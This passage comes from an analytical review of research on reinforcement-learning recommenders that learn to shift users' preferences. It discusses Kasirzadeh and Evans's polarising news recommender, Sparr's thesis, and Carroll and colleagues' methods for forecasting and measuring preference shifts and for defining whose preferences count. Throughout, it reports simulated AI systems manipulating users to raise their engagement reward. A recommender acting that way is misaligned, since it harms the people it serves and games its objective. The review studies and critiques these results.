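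Kasirzadeh and Evans also tested the recommender on four readers who had not appeared in training. Two were extreme partisans and two were "anti-centrists", one on each side. The same three phases appeared, which they present as evidence that the strategy is robust. This is rather weak evidence, because a table cannot generalise to click records that did not occur in training. The new readers must mostly have produced the same records as the training readers, which isn't surprising when a record contains only six small numbers.

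### A crude rule that did about as well

Kasirzadeh and Evans compared the learned policy with a simple baseline they wrote by hand. It recommends the first ten articles at random, then always shows articles from the source with the highest click rate so far. This baseline earned about as many clicks as the learned policy.

Kasirzadeh and Evans think the result is more worrying because policies that didn't exploit tampering would have performed almost as well, yet the algorithm learned the polarising one each time they retrained it. They concede that the baseline may make a few polarising recommendations by chance.

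Those chance recommendations matter more than the concession implies. The random opening shows the strong-left reader 3.3 right-wing articles on average, which raises her probability of clicking on left-wing ones from 40% to about 48%. If the baseline then correctly picks the left-wing source, it gets about 11.7 clicks in total, compared with 10 without the polarisation effect. So the baseline also benefits from polarising her, even though it wasn't designed or trained to do so.

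The same calculation can be done for a simplified version of the learned policy, in which the recommender splits the first seven articles evenly between left-wing and centrist, then shows eight right-wing ones and finishes with fifteen left-wing ones. At the average factor, this policy gets about 11.8 clicks, almost the same as the baseline, but it leaves the reader at 61% instead of 48%. Both policies induce a preference shift, but only the learned one is a candidate for user tampering, because the baseline would follow the same rule even if articles had no effect on readers.

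By the same calculation, if the recommender skipped the polarising phase after using seven articles to learn about her, and showed her left-wing articles for the remaining 23, it would get about 11.0 clicks instead of 11.8. A learner with unlimited simulated readers can find this 7% advantage. Finding it among real people would be harder if their opinions changed more slowly than the simulated readers' opinions, or changed for many other reasons at the same time.

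### The comparison that is missing

Kasirzadeh and Evans's definition of user tampering calls for a second training run in which articles have no effect on opinions. This would be easy to do by setting the polarisation factor to 1, but they don't report doing it. They infer exploitation from the policy itself, because it shows partisans many articles they are unlikely to click on.

The inference is reasonable. With the factor at 1, showing a right-wing article to the strong-left reader would lose the recommender 0.3 clicks and gain it only information about her, and by the second quarter it has done most of its testing. Some of those articles may still be leftover testing or the result of imperfect training, and the missing run would have shown how many.

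Taken literally, the definition is also too easy to satisfy, because the two policies need to differ in only one of 1.6 million states. Kasirzadeh and Evans mention small variations each time they retrained the recommender, so two training runs in the same world would almost certainly differ somewhere. A more useful test would check whether the number of opposing articles that partisans see differs more between the two worlds than between repeated runs in one of them.

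### Does this apply to every recommender that plans ahead?

The first version of the paper ends with a much broader claim, that a media recommender built entirely with reinforcement learning will be either unsafe or, almost certainly, commercially unviable. Kasirzadeh and Evans argue that companies measure success at least partly by how users behave, and use reinforcement learning because it can account for how today's recommendation affects later results. To do this, the system needs a record of how users responded earlier. Those responses depend on users' opinions, which recommendations affect, so the system's recommendations can always influence its reward by changing opinions. This remains true if the company rewards reading time instead of clicks. They conclude that the system can learn user tampering unless the company stops rewarding engagement or stops planning ahead.

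Kasirzadeh and Evans expect the same thing to happen outside politics. In one of their examples, a drinks company's advertisement features somebody who has just played basketball. A recommender learns to show people posts about basketball before the advertisement, because some of them will become interested in the sport and then respond better to the advertisement.

The argument is weakest at its last step. The path shows that a recommender could have an incentive to change opinions, but not that it has one, as the example with two articles left to show illustrates. Even where the incentive exists, the gain may be tiny, and Everitt, Carey and colleagues say their method can't compare the strength of different incentives. They also describe a middle option between rewarding engagement and ignoring it. A company could reward the system for the clicks that a separately trained model predicts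 from the original user, before any recommendations have influenced her. Changing her opinions would then not increase the system's reward, though it would still have an incentive to show her things she likes. This works only if the model predicts the original user's clicks and not those she would make after recommendations have influenced her.

The version published in 2023 is worded more cautiously. According to its abstract, the findings suggest that safety would require "a fundamental shift in the design" of such systems.

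### Deep Q-learning with different readers

*Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems* (Sparr, 2022), a master's thesis inspired by the first version of the paper, did use deep Q-learning, but it also changed the readers. Each reader has a single political belief between −1 (left) and 1 (right), and articles come in seven categories from far left to far right. An article close to a reader's belief pulls her towards the article's position, while a distant one pushes her away. She is most likely to click on articles near her own position, and may leave for good if too many recommendations are bad. The recommender sees a history of up to 100 recommendations, and gets a reward of 1 for a click and −1 if she leaves.

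Sparr tested the trained recommender on 1,000 readers for up to 500 steps each. Readers clicked on 60% of its recommendations, compared with 17% for random recommendations and 61% for a hand-written rule. The rule uses 25 recommendations to find a reader's favourite category and then shows her that category. The trained recommender shifted readers' beliefs little on average, but it gathered them around the two existing peaks in the population, one on each side. This moved the two camps further apart on average but also made extreme views rarer.

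The same algorithm learned to polarise simulated readers when Sparr rewarded it only for clicks on far-left and far-right articles. It first showed moderate partisans articles that matched their views, which made them more engaged and so easier to influence, then switched to extreme articles. Most readers ended up near one end of the scale or the other, although about half of those who started in the centre quit before that could happen. Deep Q-learning can evidently find a strategy that shifts readers first and earns its reward later.

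The recommender in Sparr's simulation had no reason to polarise readers when every click counted equally. The chance of a click there depends on the distance between the article and the reader's belief, so a moderate shown moderate articles clicks about as often as an extremist shown extreme ones. In Kasirzadeh and Evans's study, by contrast, polarising partisans can raise the share of their own side's articles they click on from 40% to 75%, so Sparr's result doesn't contradict theirs.

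## Can a recommender's effect on preferences be estimated before it is deployed?

Krueger and colleagues, Kasirzadeh and Evans, and Sparr knew how their simulated readers would change because they had written the rules for those changes. But a company has only logs of what it showed its customers and what they picked. Carroll and colleagues asked whether such logs are enough to predict how people's preferences would change under a recommender the company hasn't deployed yet.

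Carroll and colleagues' study contains two models of the user. The *ground-truth users* are simulated people, written by hand to stand in for the public. The *learned model* is a neural network that estimates what these users want and how that is changing, using only the slates they saw and the items they chose. A company using the method would keep the learned model and replace the ground-truth users with its own customers. The experimenters use simulated users so that they can check the network's estimates.

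### Tastes as directions on a circle

A ground-truth user's preference is a direction on a circle, which the program rounds to one of 36 bins of ten degrees each. Items are directions on the same circle. The user's engagement with an item is the cosine of the angle between the item and the preference, which is 1 for a perfect match, 0 for an item at right angles to the preference and −1 for its opposite. The recommender's reward is this engagement value rather than a count of clicks, which would be useless because users must choose something from every slate. Carroll and colleagues admit that this forced choice is unrealistic and suggest adding an option to choose nothing.

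A slate in this environment is a mixture, with a certain share of content from each of the 36 bins. The choice model is a conditional logit, a standard formula for choices among several options. The probability that a user picks an item of type *x* is proportional to

(share of *x* in the slate) × exp(β × engagement with *x*)

where β measures how consistently she follows her taste. Suppose half of a slate matches her taste exactly and the other half is 60° away from it. With β at 1 she picks a matching item 62% of the time, and with β at 4 she does so 88% of the time.

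### How the simulated users change

For the preference dynamics, Carroll and colleagues adapted a theory of "chosen preferences" that the economist Douglas Bernheim and colleagues published in 2021. The users partly choose what to want, and they lean towards wants that they expect to be able to satisfy. Each step has three parts:

1. The user forms an expectation about future feeds from the slate in front of her. The program cubes the share of each type of content and rescales the results to add up to 1, which exaggerates whatever is most common. If a slate is 60% sport and 40% politics, she expects about 77% sport from then on. This imitates availability bias, the tendency to judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind.
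2. She puts a value on every preference she could adopt next. The value is λ times the engagement she expects by the standards of her current preference, plus (1 − λ) times the engagement she expects by the standards of the new one.
3. She adopts one of these preferences at random, and those with a higher value are more likely.

Carroll and colleagues call λ a flexibility parameter and set it to 0.9. The name is misleading because λ multiplies the term for the user's current preference, so a value of 0.9 makes that preference fairly resistant to change.

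The printed formula also needs some interpretation. It draws the future item from the feed she expects, whichever preference she adopts. Taken literally, that would make the λ term the same for every preference she could adopt, and her current preference would have no influence on the next one. The rule works as Carroll and colleagues describe only if the item is the one she would choose after adopting the new preference, so the calculations below assume that.

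The slate affects what the user wants next, but her pick from it does not. Similarly, articles in the other two environments influenced readers whether or not they clicked.

### Two places where users are easier to please

Users start with preferences around 130°, with a standard deviation of 20°. Carroll and colleagues made β vary around the circle so that the recommender would have something to exploit. β has a peak of 1 at 80° and a peak of 4 at 270°. Users near these peaks choose more consistently, so they get items that suit them better. Both peaks are therefore attractors, since users favour preferences that promise more engagement.

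The recommender's incentive to shift preferences is easy to calculate for a feed that contains every type of content equally. The average engagement per step is then I₁(β)/I₀(β), a ratio of modified Bessel functions. This is about 0.45 for a user at 80° and 0.86 for a user at 270°, so over ten steps the recommender gets about 4.5 points of engagement from the first user and 8.6 from the second.

A recommender that can tailor its slates has less to gain, however. The recommenders in the experiment chose among six slates, each a bell curve around a different direction with a standard deviation of 60°. If a slate of that width is centred exactly on the user's taste, she gives about 0.74 per step at 80° and 0.89 at 270°. The difference falls from 0.42 to 0.15 because a focused slate removes most of the items that an inconsistent user might pick by mistake. A predictable user's advantage is largely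 that she can find what she likes in a mixed feed, and a recommender that knows a user's taste can do much of that searching for her.

The rule for changing preferences determines which attractor users reach without any pushing. For a user at 130° who expects an evenly mixed feed, these are the values of moving straight to each attractor. The lower row shows what would happen if 0.9 were the weight on the new preference instead:

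| Weight on current preference | Value of moving to 80° | Value of moving to 270° |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 (as printed) | 0.30 | −0.51 |
| 0.1 (weights swapped) | 0.43 | 0.71 |

With the printed weights, the simulated user favours 80°, which is only 50° away. If the weights were swapped, the user would move towards 270° without being steered, and the recommender could add little to the shift. Consistent with the printed weights, Carroll and colleagues found that the natural preference shift, the change under a recommender that picks at random, went towards the attractor with less engagement.

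So to shift its users' preferences to 270°, a recommender has to lead them there with narrow slates. A user who expects an evenly mixed feed has a reason to keep her current taste, because she can still find items that suit it. If she instead expects only items around 190°, she will get roughly the same items whatever preference she adopts. Keeping her old taste then gains her almost nothing, while moving closer to 190° lets her enjoy the items she gets.

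### Where the two recommenders took their users

Carroll and colleagues trained two recommenders with the same reinforcement learning algorithm and network, one with the discount factor γ at 0 and the other with γ at 0.99. At every step, they gave both recommenders the best possible estimate of the user's current preference, calculated with full knowledge of the simulation's rules. No real recommender has information this good, but Carroll and colleagues say that providing it sped up training without changing which policy was best.

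The long-horizon recommender averaged a total engagement of 7.49 per user, against 5.71 for the myopic one. It moved users' preferences far from where they started and concentrated them in a narrow region around the 270° attractor. The myopic recommender moved preferences in the same direction, but much less. With random recommendations, preferences stayed more spread out and drifted the opposite way, towards 80°.

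The higher score suggests that the long-horizon recommender gained from the move. If sessions lasted ten steps, as they did in the training data, a score of 7.49 is about 0.75 per step. A user whose preferences stayed at exactly 80° throughout, with every slate centred on them, would give only 0.74 per step. Actual sessions near 80° would score lower, because users' preferences keep drifting and the recommender has only six slates to choose from.

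The drift under the myopic recommender is harder to explain, because nothing in its training rewarded moving users, and Carroll and colleagues don't trace the cause. Possibly, slates that follow a user's taste also narrow what she expects to see. That would weaken the pull of 80° and let her taste wander in small steps. If she came near 270°, she would tend to stay there.

Carroll and colleagues say they chose the set-up so that a long-horizon recommender would act on its incentive to change users. The gap between 7.49 and 5.71 therefore doesn't measure how much a real site could gain by changing its users. In the study, the set-up provides a large, known shift that a method for predicting shifts should detect.

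### Working out preferences from choices

The learned model is a small transformer, the type of network behind modern language models. Training it takes three operations, repeated over all the logged sessions:

1. The network receives the slates and choices so far and produces a belief about the user's next preference, meaning a probability for every direction on the circle. The belief can have up to four humps, so it can represent a user who probably prefers 80° but might prefer 270°.
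2. An assumed choice model combines this belief with the next slate to give a probability for each item.
3. The training algorithm compares these probabilities with the item the user actually chose, and adjusts the network so that this item would have had a higher probability.

In a made-up example, the network gives a 70% chance that a user prefers sport and a 30% chance that she prefers politics. According to the choice model, a sports lover would pick the match report from the next slate 80% of the time, and a politics lover would pick it 30% of the time. The predicted chance that she picks the match report is therefore 0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 30% = 65%. If she picks the election story instead, training shifts the network's estimates for users with similar histories towards politics. The calculation never uses her true preference. The network learns to estimate preferences only because good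 estimates improve its predictions of choices.

To forecast the effect of a new recommender, Carroll and colleagues run the network in a loop. The network produces a belief about a user's preferences from the user's real history, and the new recommender picks a slate. The program then samples a choice from the predicted probabilities and adds it to the history as if the user had made it. The loop repeats with the extended history for as many steps as the forecast needs. Each run simulates one possible user who fits the data, and averaging over many runs gives the expected preferences at each later step.

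The loop soon leads to histories that the old recommender never produced, and the network's estimates may be inaccurate for them. Carroll and colleagues hope real logs would help, because companies have usually tried many different policies.

### What would the user have wanted otherwise?

These forecasts start from users' current preferences. If the old recommender has already pushed a user to an extreme, a forecast may show that the new one would leave her there, which could look harmless. Carroll and colleagues therefore built a second version, which estimates what the same user's preferences would have been if she had used a different recommender from the start.

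The estimate requires two more networks. One learns to predict a user's first choice from her later ones. Bayes' rule combines this prediction with the first choice she made to give a probability distribution over her original preferences. The other network starts from that distribution and learns to reproduce her actual history. Once trained, it can start from the same distribution and simulate how she would respond to a different recommender's slates.

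Nobody can train such a network on true examples, because no log records what a user would have done given different recommendations. When the method works backward, it recovers a belief about the user's original preference, but nothing else that affected how she would change, such as what she expected from her feed.

In their experiments, Carroll and colleagues needed this version only for the random recommender, which shows the same evenly mixed slate every time. They could therefore use a network to predict the preferences directly, without simulating any choices. They did not use the full procedure, in which the recommender responds to the user's choices.

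### How good were the estimates?

Carroll and colleagues simulated 10,000 sessions of ten steps each, trained the networks on 7,500 of them and tested them on the rest. As a benchmark they used exact inference, which uses the true preference dynamics and so extracts as much information from the choices as possible. The learned model predicted next preferences and choices about as well as this benchmark, although it had to learn the dynamics from the data. Its estimates of original preferences were also close. It did somewhat worse at the counterfactual task of predicting what users would have wanted under the random recommender.

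Carroll and colleagues also tested the forecasts on a whole population. They compared the preferences of 1,000 ground-truth users under the random recommender with those from 1,000 runs of the learned model, and the two sets looked much alike. They present this as a prediction about a recommender for which the network had no data.

The training data came very close to the random recommender's behavior. In half of the sessions, the program showed the same evenly mixed slate as the random recommender 80% of the time and a random focused slate otherwise. The chance that all ten slates in such a session were evenly mixed is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, so about 400 of the 7,500 training sessions should have been exactly what the random recommender would have produced. Carroll and colleagues made the data similar on purpose, reasoning that a company would probably have logs from something close to the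 policy it considers safe. The test shows that the method can predict a short way beyond its training data.

A recommender that pushes users hard towards one place is a better test, and there the learned model did less well. Carroll and colleagues used it to estimate the engagement of two long-horizon recommenders. One had trained on the ground-truth users, and the other had trained only on imaginary users from the learned model:

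| Long-horizon recommender trained on | True engagement | Learned model's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Ground-truth users | 7.49 | 5.58 |
| Learned model | 6.40 | 6.49 |

For the more successful recommender, the estimate is a quarter too low, and the learned model also underestimated how far users had moved from their original preferences. The likely reason is that the training slates didn't respond to the user at all, so probably few sessions contained the sustained push that this recommender applied. These underestimates are a problem because a company would use such a model mainly to catch recommenders of this kind. The ranking was more accurate. Both of these recommenders scored worse overall than versions trained with a penalty for shifting preferences, in the estimates as in the true figures.

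The second row raises a different worry: a user model good enough to predict manipulation may also be good enough to train a recommender to manipulate. The recommender in that row was trained only on a model built from logs, never on ground-truth users, yet it earned more from those users than the myopic recommender, which earned 5.71.

### The choice model has to come from somewhere

The method learns how preferences change, but it relies on a given model of how preferences lead to choices. In the main experiments, Carroll and colleagues gave it the true choice model, including the true value of β at every point on the circle, so the network didn't have to learn that users choose most consistently near 270°.

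They argue that some assumption like this is nearly unavoidable. They say the standard method for learning the hidden dynamics and the choice model together assumes linear dynamics and a known number of hidden quantities, neither of which is likely to hold for real people. A company could avoid the problem by predicting only behaviour, but then it would have no estimate of preferences.

Estimation is difficult because different beliefs about preferences can fit the same choices. Suppose a user's taste stays fixed at 80°, but she chooses rather loosely (β = 1). When she is shown evenly mixed slates, she picks items from all over the circle, and their average match with 80° is 0.45. An analyst who wrongly assumes that β is 4 can reproduce nearly the same spread of choices by supposing that her taste wanders widely around 80°. The analyst would then mistake loose choices for changing tastes,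 a serious error in a study of whether a recommender changes what people want.

Carroll and colleagues tested a moderately wrong choice model, with altered values of β around the circle, and the estimates of preferences remained close to the benchmark. Larger errors in the choice model made the estimates worse. A wrong choice model also predicted choices less accurately, so a company could compare candidate models by how well they predict the choices it observes. This would not help where two models predict the choices equally well.

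The conditional logit may itself be the wrong kind of formula. It implies that adding a third option to a slate reduces the other two options' shares of choices by the same proportion. *Understanding or Manipulation* (Zhu, Qin and colleagues, 2022) simulates travellers who don't behave this way, because they compare the options and avoid the ones they would regret. With the paper's formula and example values, a traveller choosing between a fast, expensive option and a slow, cheap one picks the fast one 39% of the time and the slow one 35%. When a decoy is added that is slower than the slow option and costs more, the fast option falls to 24%, but the slow one falls only to 33% because it looks good beside the decoy.

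The traveller's tastes are the same in both cases, but a method that assumes the logit formula could interpret the second set of choices as a growing taste for slow travel. Recommenders can learn to use this effect. Zhu and colleagues trained one algorithm that scores each item separately and another that also accounts for the neighbouring items. When the training data contained many decoys, the second algorithm got more clicks than the first, but a smaller share of its clicks went to the travellers' favourites.

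### Attempts with data from real people

A recommender's effect on preferences would be harder to estimate from a working site's logs than from the simulated data. In the simulation, the program picked slates without regard to the user, which made the data much like a randomised experiment. A real recommender shows someone cooking videos because it predicts that she is interested in cooking. If she watches more of them afterwards, the recommender may have created the interest or only detected it early. The learned model can account for the slates and choices in a user's history, but a commercial system may also have used her searches, her location or the time of day, which that history doesn't include.

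In *A Causal View for Item-level Effect of Recommendation on User Preference*, Cai, Feng and colleagues (2023) studied this problem using real logs. Their larger dataset came from Microsoft News and recorded about 98 million recommendations to 750,000 users. For a pair of articles, they asked whether being shown one made people more likely to click on the other later. To separate cause from coincidence, they compared people within short periods and matched each person who had been shown the first article with someone who hadn't but who had similar click rates, both overall and for that category of news.

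For pairs of articles with overlapping audiences, the estimated effect was positive 57% of the time and averaged 0.75 percentage points, which is substantial on a site where people clicked on about 4% of what they saw. The effect was positive 66% of the time and averaged 1.2 points for pairs in the same category, but it was positive only 48% of the time for pairs in different categories. Cai and colleagues conclude that recommendations on Microsoft News unavoidably lead to filter bubbles, in which people's existing preferences keep getting stronger.

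The evidence doesn't support such a firm conclusion. The study counted two articles as similar when the same people had clicked on both, so anyone the recommender had chosen for the first article was likely to enjoy the second anyway. Matching on two click rates can't capture an interest in, say, one football club. Even on those rates, 8% of the groups still differed significantly after matching, compared with 41% before any adjustment and the 1% expected by chance. There is no ground truth to show how much of the remaining effect is real. The study also estimates the effects of single articles, and a forecast for a new recommender would have to add up thousands of them.

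Other studies of real data leave open how much the recommender itself changes preferences. *Causal Disentangled Recommendation Against User Preference Shifts* (2023) includes a method that learns from book data how readers' interests change, such as a sudden loss of interest in children's books. *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (2024) notes that this work mainly concerns changes with outside causes, not necessarily those caused by recommendations. In *An Offer you Cannot Refuse?* (2023), Rystrøm used Amazon book ratings from 1998 to 2018 to test whether it had become harder for users to change their preferences. Rystrøm warns of bias in the sample and says the measure may not capture this difficulty. Such a study also examines systems that millions of people have already used, whereas Carroll and colleagues wanted to estimate a system's effect before anyone had used it.

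Google has come closer to predicting a recommender's effect on behaviour before deployment. In *Minimizing Live Experiments in Recommender Systems*, Hsu, Mladenov and colleagues (2024) built simulated users to test ways of asking new YouTube Music customers about their tastes. They designed the user models to remain reliable when the system behaves in new ways, and connected them to the company's production software. The simulations reliably predicted how new algorithms would perform with real customers on the company's main metrics.

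Hsu and colleagues checked a forecast for an untried system against the behavior of real users, which Carroll and colleagues did not do. But the forecast covered how people would respond to a short exchange when they started using the service, not how months of recommendations would change their taste in music. To test a forecast of changes in taste, a company would have to measure what its users wanted before and after, for instance by asking them, because clicks alone can't distinguish a change in taste from a change in how users choose.

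## Which changes in preference do the studies count as manipulation?

People's tastes change all the time, often for good reasons, and any recommender will influence them somehow. A company therefore couldn't judge whether a change was bad just from a forecast of what people will want after a year of recommendations, even if the forecast were perfect. To call a change manipulation, one needs something to compare it with, and the three studies use different comparisons.

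### Three comparisons

Krueger and colleagues compared recommenders trained with and without population-based training. The audience and its interests shifted in both cases, so they counted only the extra shift under population-based training as evidence that recommenders exploited the incentive. They judge a shift by whether it fits the designers' goal, rather than treating all shifts as bad. A collision warning that makes drivers brake serves the goal of reducing crashes, but a recommender that changes readers' interests doesn't serve the goal of predicting existing readers better. The paper also mentions influence that users would not endorse.

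Kasirzadeh and Evans compare the policy the recommender learned with the one it would have learned if articles had no effect on opinions. Their definition concerns why the recommender picks its articles and doesn't settle whether the reader is worse off.

Carroll and colleagues compare the users themselves, setting the preferences people end up with against preferences they might otherwise have had.

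These standards can give different results for the same reader. Suppose a reader starts out clicking on 60% of sensational articles and 50% of dry ones, and her click rate on sensational articles rises to 90% under a myopic recommender. By Kasirzadeh and Evans's definition, there is no tampering, because the recommender would have shown her the same articles if her tastes had been fixed. In Krueger and colleagues' experiment, she would belong to the comparison group. But Carroll and colleagues would measure a large shift from her initial preferences.

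Changes that users welcome can also count as user tampering. Suppose a music service plays easy operas to newcomers because people who come to love opera listen for hours. It wouldn't do so if tastes were fixed, so this meets the definition even if the listeners are delighted. Kasirzadeh and Evans also use "preferences", "opinions", "beliefs" and "interests" interchangeably, so a recommender that gets more clicks later by first telling people something true and important would count too.

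### Distance from a "safe shift"

Carroll and colleagues don't try to define bad shifts. They name a few shifts that they somewhat trust, which they call "safe shifts", and measure how far a recommender's effect is from these. The distance is

D = Σₜ E[xₜ · uₜ − xₜ · vₜ]

where xₜ is the item the user picks at step t, uₜ is her preference at that step under the recommender, and vₜ is the preference she would have had under the safe shift. Each product is an engagement value, the cosine of the angle between item and preference. E stands for the average over possible outcomes, and Σ adds up the steps. In words, take the items she actually picked, value them by her present taste, and subtract what they would have been worth to the person she would otherwise have been.

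If a user initially wanted items at 130° and now wants and picks items at 190°, those items are worth 1 to her. They would have been worth 0.5 under her initial preferences, so that step adds 0.5 to the distance from those preferences.

Carroll and colleagues use two baselines for vₜ:

- **Initial preferences.** vₜ is the preference she started with, at every step.
- **Natural preference shift.** vₜ is what she would want at step t if a random recommender had picked her slates all along.

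Ideally, the second baseline would describe a user who has access to all content, can process it, and has full control over how her preferences develop. Nobody can collect data from such a user, so the baseline uses a random feed instead, which at least removes the recommender's influence over what she sees.

The paper reports the second half of the subtraction, the engagement valued by each baseline's preferences, so a higher score means closer to the safe shift. The last two rows below convert these scores to distances by subtracting them from the first row:

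| | Myopic recommender | Long-horizon recommender |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement, by actual preferences | 5.71 | 7.49 |
| Engagement, by initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 |
| Engagement, by natural-shift preferences | 2.01 | −1.09 |
| Total of the three scores, as published | 9.69 | 6.33 |
| Distance from initial preferences | 3.72 | 7.57 |
| Distance from natural shift | 3.70 | 8.58 |

The long-horizon recommender gets more engagement but is about twice as far from both baselines. A score of −0.08 means that, judged by users' initial preferences, the items they picked would have been worth nothing on average. With the preferences they would have developed under a random feed, users would have mildly disliked those items.

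Carroll and colleagues treat the total as a better guide to value than any one score, and by that total the long-horizon recommender is 35% worse. This figure understates the gap because the total includes the extra engagement the recommender gained by changing its users. On the two baseline scores alone, the long-horizon recommender gets −1.17, compared with 4.00 for the alternative.

D measures how much a user's old and new selves disagree about the items she picked, so it is also not quite a distance in the ordinary sense and could miss a large change in taste. If her taste has moved from 130° to 190° but she picks items at 160°, both selves value them at 0.87, and D is zero despite the 60° change.

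A random feed also has a nonzero distance from itself. Suppose it moves a user's preference to 60° or 100° with equal probability, and she picks items that match her taste exactly. Half the time, a second run would leave her preference 40° away, where she would value those items at only 0.77 rather than 1, so the average distance is about 0.12 per step. Some of any measured distance from natural shift may therefore be due to chance. Carroll and colleagues say that other measures could easily replace this one.

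### Problems with the baselines

If initial preferences are the baseline, all learning counts against the recommender. Somebody who discovers chemistry through a video site has moved away from her initial preferences, and so has somebody who discovers a conspiracy theory. Moving away from the tastes a person had when the measurement began also counts against the recommender, even if an earlier recommender gave her those tastes. Carroll and colleagues call this baseline very crude and say they don't want a system that actively tries to keep people's preferences static.

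Natural preference shift allows for change, but a random feed also influences users, and it reflects whatever people have published. If 70% of a site's articles are sensational, a random feed will be about 70% sensational too. A simulated user who follows Carroll and colleagues' rule for expectations will then expect 93% of articles to be sensational from then on, and her "natural" taste will adapt to that.

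In the actual experiment the content was evenly spread, but random recommendations still moved most users towards the attractor at 80° because they started near it. If they had started at 220°, the calculation in the previous section would give 0.59 for moving to 270° and −0.26 for moving to 80°. Natural shift would then probably have led to 270°, where the long-horizon recommender takes people, and that destination would have looked far less suspicious.

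The two baselines can also conflict. Suppose natural shift would take a user from 130° to exactly 80°, and she always picks items matching her taste. If a recommender keeps her at 130°, her preferences are at distance 0 from her initial ones but 0.36 per step from natural shift. If it moves her to 80°, the two distances are swapped. Oddly, the total score is highest if the recommender settles her at 105°, halfway between the two.

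Kasirzadeh and Evans think the distinction between natural and induced change needs more research, though they credit Carroll and colleagues with progress on it. They give the example of a user who becomes interested in politics of her own accord. A system that relied on an old model of her preferences would serve her poorly, because it would keep showing her little politics.

Carroll and colleagues reply that the metrics are deliberately conservative, and that a large distance is a reason to investigate a recommender, not proof that it manipulates anyone. They accept that their list of safe shifts is incomplete, so the method will penalise some harmless recommenders. They add that ordinary engagement metrics don't account for changes in preference, so a system could completely change what a user wants and still appear to perform well.

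This is a reasonable answer to the objection about false alarms, and a rough warning is better than none. But it doesn't address harmful shifts that the metrics miss. If people shown a random feed would drift into gambling, a recommender that led them there at the same pace would look safe. The paper also doesn't say how much distance should cause concern. And because the metrics leave out the user's own view of the change, one she would welcome can score the same as an equally large one she would resent.

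### A decision problem with changing preferences

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, asked which of a person's preferences an AI system should satisfy when it can change them. The standard model for reinforcement learning, the Markov decision process, has one fixed reward function. Their version, the dynamic-reward Markov decision process (DR-MDP), has a whole family of them. Its five parts are:

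- S, the possible states of the outside world
- Θ, the possible "cognitive states" of the person, which include anything that affects her judgements, such as preferences, beliefs and moods
- A, the system's possible actions
- T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), the probability that the world moves to state s′ and the person to cognitive state θ′ after action a
- R_θ, a separate reward function for each cognitive state θ

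Each reward function can be used to rate an action taken at any time, including when the person is in a different cognitive state. For example, someone can object when sober to something she would happily agree to when drunk. A problem is "normatively ambiguous" if no single policy is best according to every reward function the person could come to have.

In the main example, an AI system can show a man called Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. In his original state, Bob gives 10 points to being left alone and −100 to being shown a conspiracy theory. If the system shows him one, he becomes a conspiracy theorist, and then gives 100 points to being shown more and −100 to being left alone. Leaving him alone would return him to his original state. Over ten steps, starting with the original Bob, the totals are:

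| Whose ratings count | Never show conspiracy theories | Always show them |
|---|---|---|
| The original Bob's | 100 | −1,000 |
| The converted Bob's | −1,000 | 1,000 |
| At each step, those of Bob as he then is | 100 | 800 |

The bottom row corresponds to a long-horizon recommender that learns from clicks, because each click reflects what the user wants at that moment. Under this rule, converting Bob gives a higher total than leaving him alone in any run of three or more steps. In a two-step run, converting him gives −100 + 100 = 0, while leaving him alone gives 20.

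Defining influence still requires a baseline. A policy influences the person if her cognitive states develop differently than they would if the system did nothing. An objective creates an incentive to influence her if every optimal policy does so. This definition of influence is broader than Kasirzadeh and Evans's idea of tampering because it includes changes that are only side effects of what the system is rewarded for.

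But a recommender has to show something, so it's unclear what doing nothing would mean. In an example about clickbait, Carroll and colleagues treat ordinary news as the default because a site ranking articles by users' votes would probably show it. They admit this choice is somewhat arbitrary. Their earlier study, from 2022, used a random feed as the default.

### Eight objectives

Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways to decide whose judgement counts. Another of their examples, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984), helps explain the results. A man named Derek has a great ambition to be a poet, even if it would make him unhappy, but he does nothing about it. His AI assistant could motivate him to become one, but he would then hate being a poet.

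| Objective | Whose judgement counts | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each step, as she then is | The system converts Bob in runs of three steps or more |
| Final reward | The person's at the end | The system converts Bob even in a single step |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | The system pushes Derek into poetry, and keeps Bob a conspiracy theorist if he starts as one |
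| Natural shifts reward | That of the person she would have been at each step without the system | The system pushes Derek into poetry |
| Myopic reward | The person's now, for the next step only | The system shows clickbait |
| Privileged reward | That of one version of her, which the designers choose | The designers may choose badly, and the system may still push her away from that version |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each step, but the system must leave her natural development unchanged | Doing nothing may be the only option |
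| ParetoUD | That of every possible version of her, none of which may rate the result below doing nothing | Doing nothing may be the only option |

Each of the first six objectives can lead to influence that seems wrong in at least one example. The last two prevent this but often make the system useless. ParetoUD rules out conspiracy theories because Bob's original self objects to them so strongly, but it would also rule out anything useful that one possible version of a person disliked. The natural-shift metric from 2022 is closest to the fourth row, and Derek's case shows that it can fail even when the baseline is known exactly. Derek would have kept his ambition without the assistant, so by that standard the assistant should push him.

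The examples are tiny, and Carroll and colleagues chose them to expose failures. The examples prove that each objective can fail, but they don't show how often it would fail on a real service. The researchers remain cautiously optimistic because people help each other acceptably without a general theory of whose preferences count.

### The same numbers with a different story

Another example casts doubt on whether any formula of this kind could identify manipulation. Diana is tired and scrolling on her couch. An AI trainer can nudge her to exercise, which she doesn't want. After exercising, she is full of energy and wants the trainer to nudge her whenever she is tired, although she knows she won't like it at the time.

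Diana's example has the same numbers as Bob's. Many people would want the system to leave Bob alone but might want it to nudge Diana. A rule that uses only the numbers must treat both cases alike, and so must a measure of distance from initial or natural preferences.

One objection is that the numbers omit important facts, such as whether the system deceived anybody. Carroll and colleagues accept that their argument partly depends on this omission. They respond that a designer could write a special rule for each simple case, but a social network would present far too many different cases, and designers would struggle to record everything relevant about each one.

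Others might argue that if the converted Bob really gets 100 points from every conspiracy theory, converting him makes his life better overall, however distasteful that seems. Carroll and colleagues answer that this assumes one can add up a person's welfare over time and compare the ratings of his different selves on one scale, and philosophers and economists dispute both assumptions. The original Bob could also exaggerate his ratings. If he rated conversion at −10,000, converting him would no longer give a higher total over ten steps. But then the converted Bob could raise his own ratings in response, and so on without end.

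One might instead rely on what a person would want if she were fully informed, impartial and calm, an idea with a long history in philosophy. This has the same practical problem as the all-seeing user behind natural preference shift. Nobody can put a real person into that condition, and Carroll and colleagues doubt that any method could reliably infer what she would want in it from the biased feedback she gives in practice.

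### Preferences about preferences

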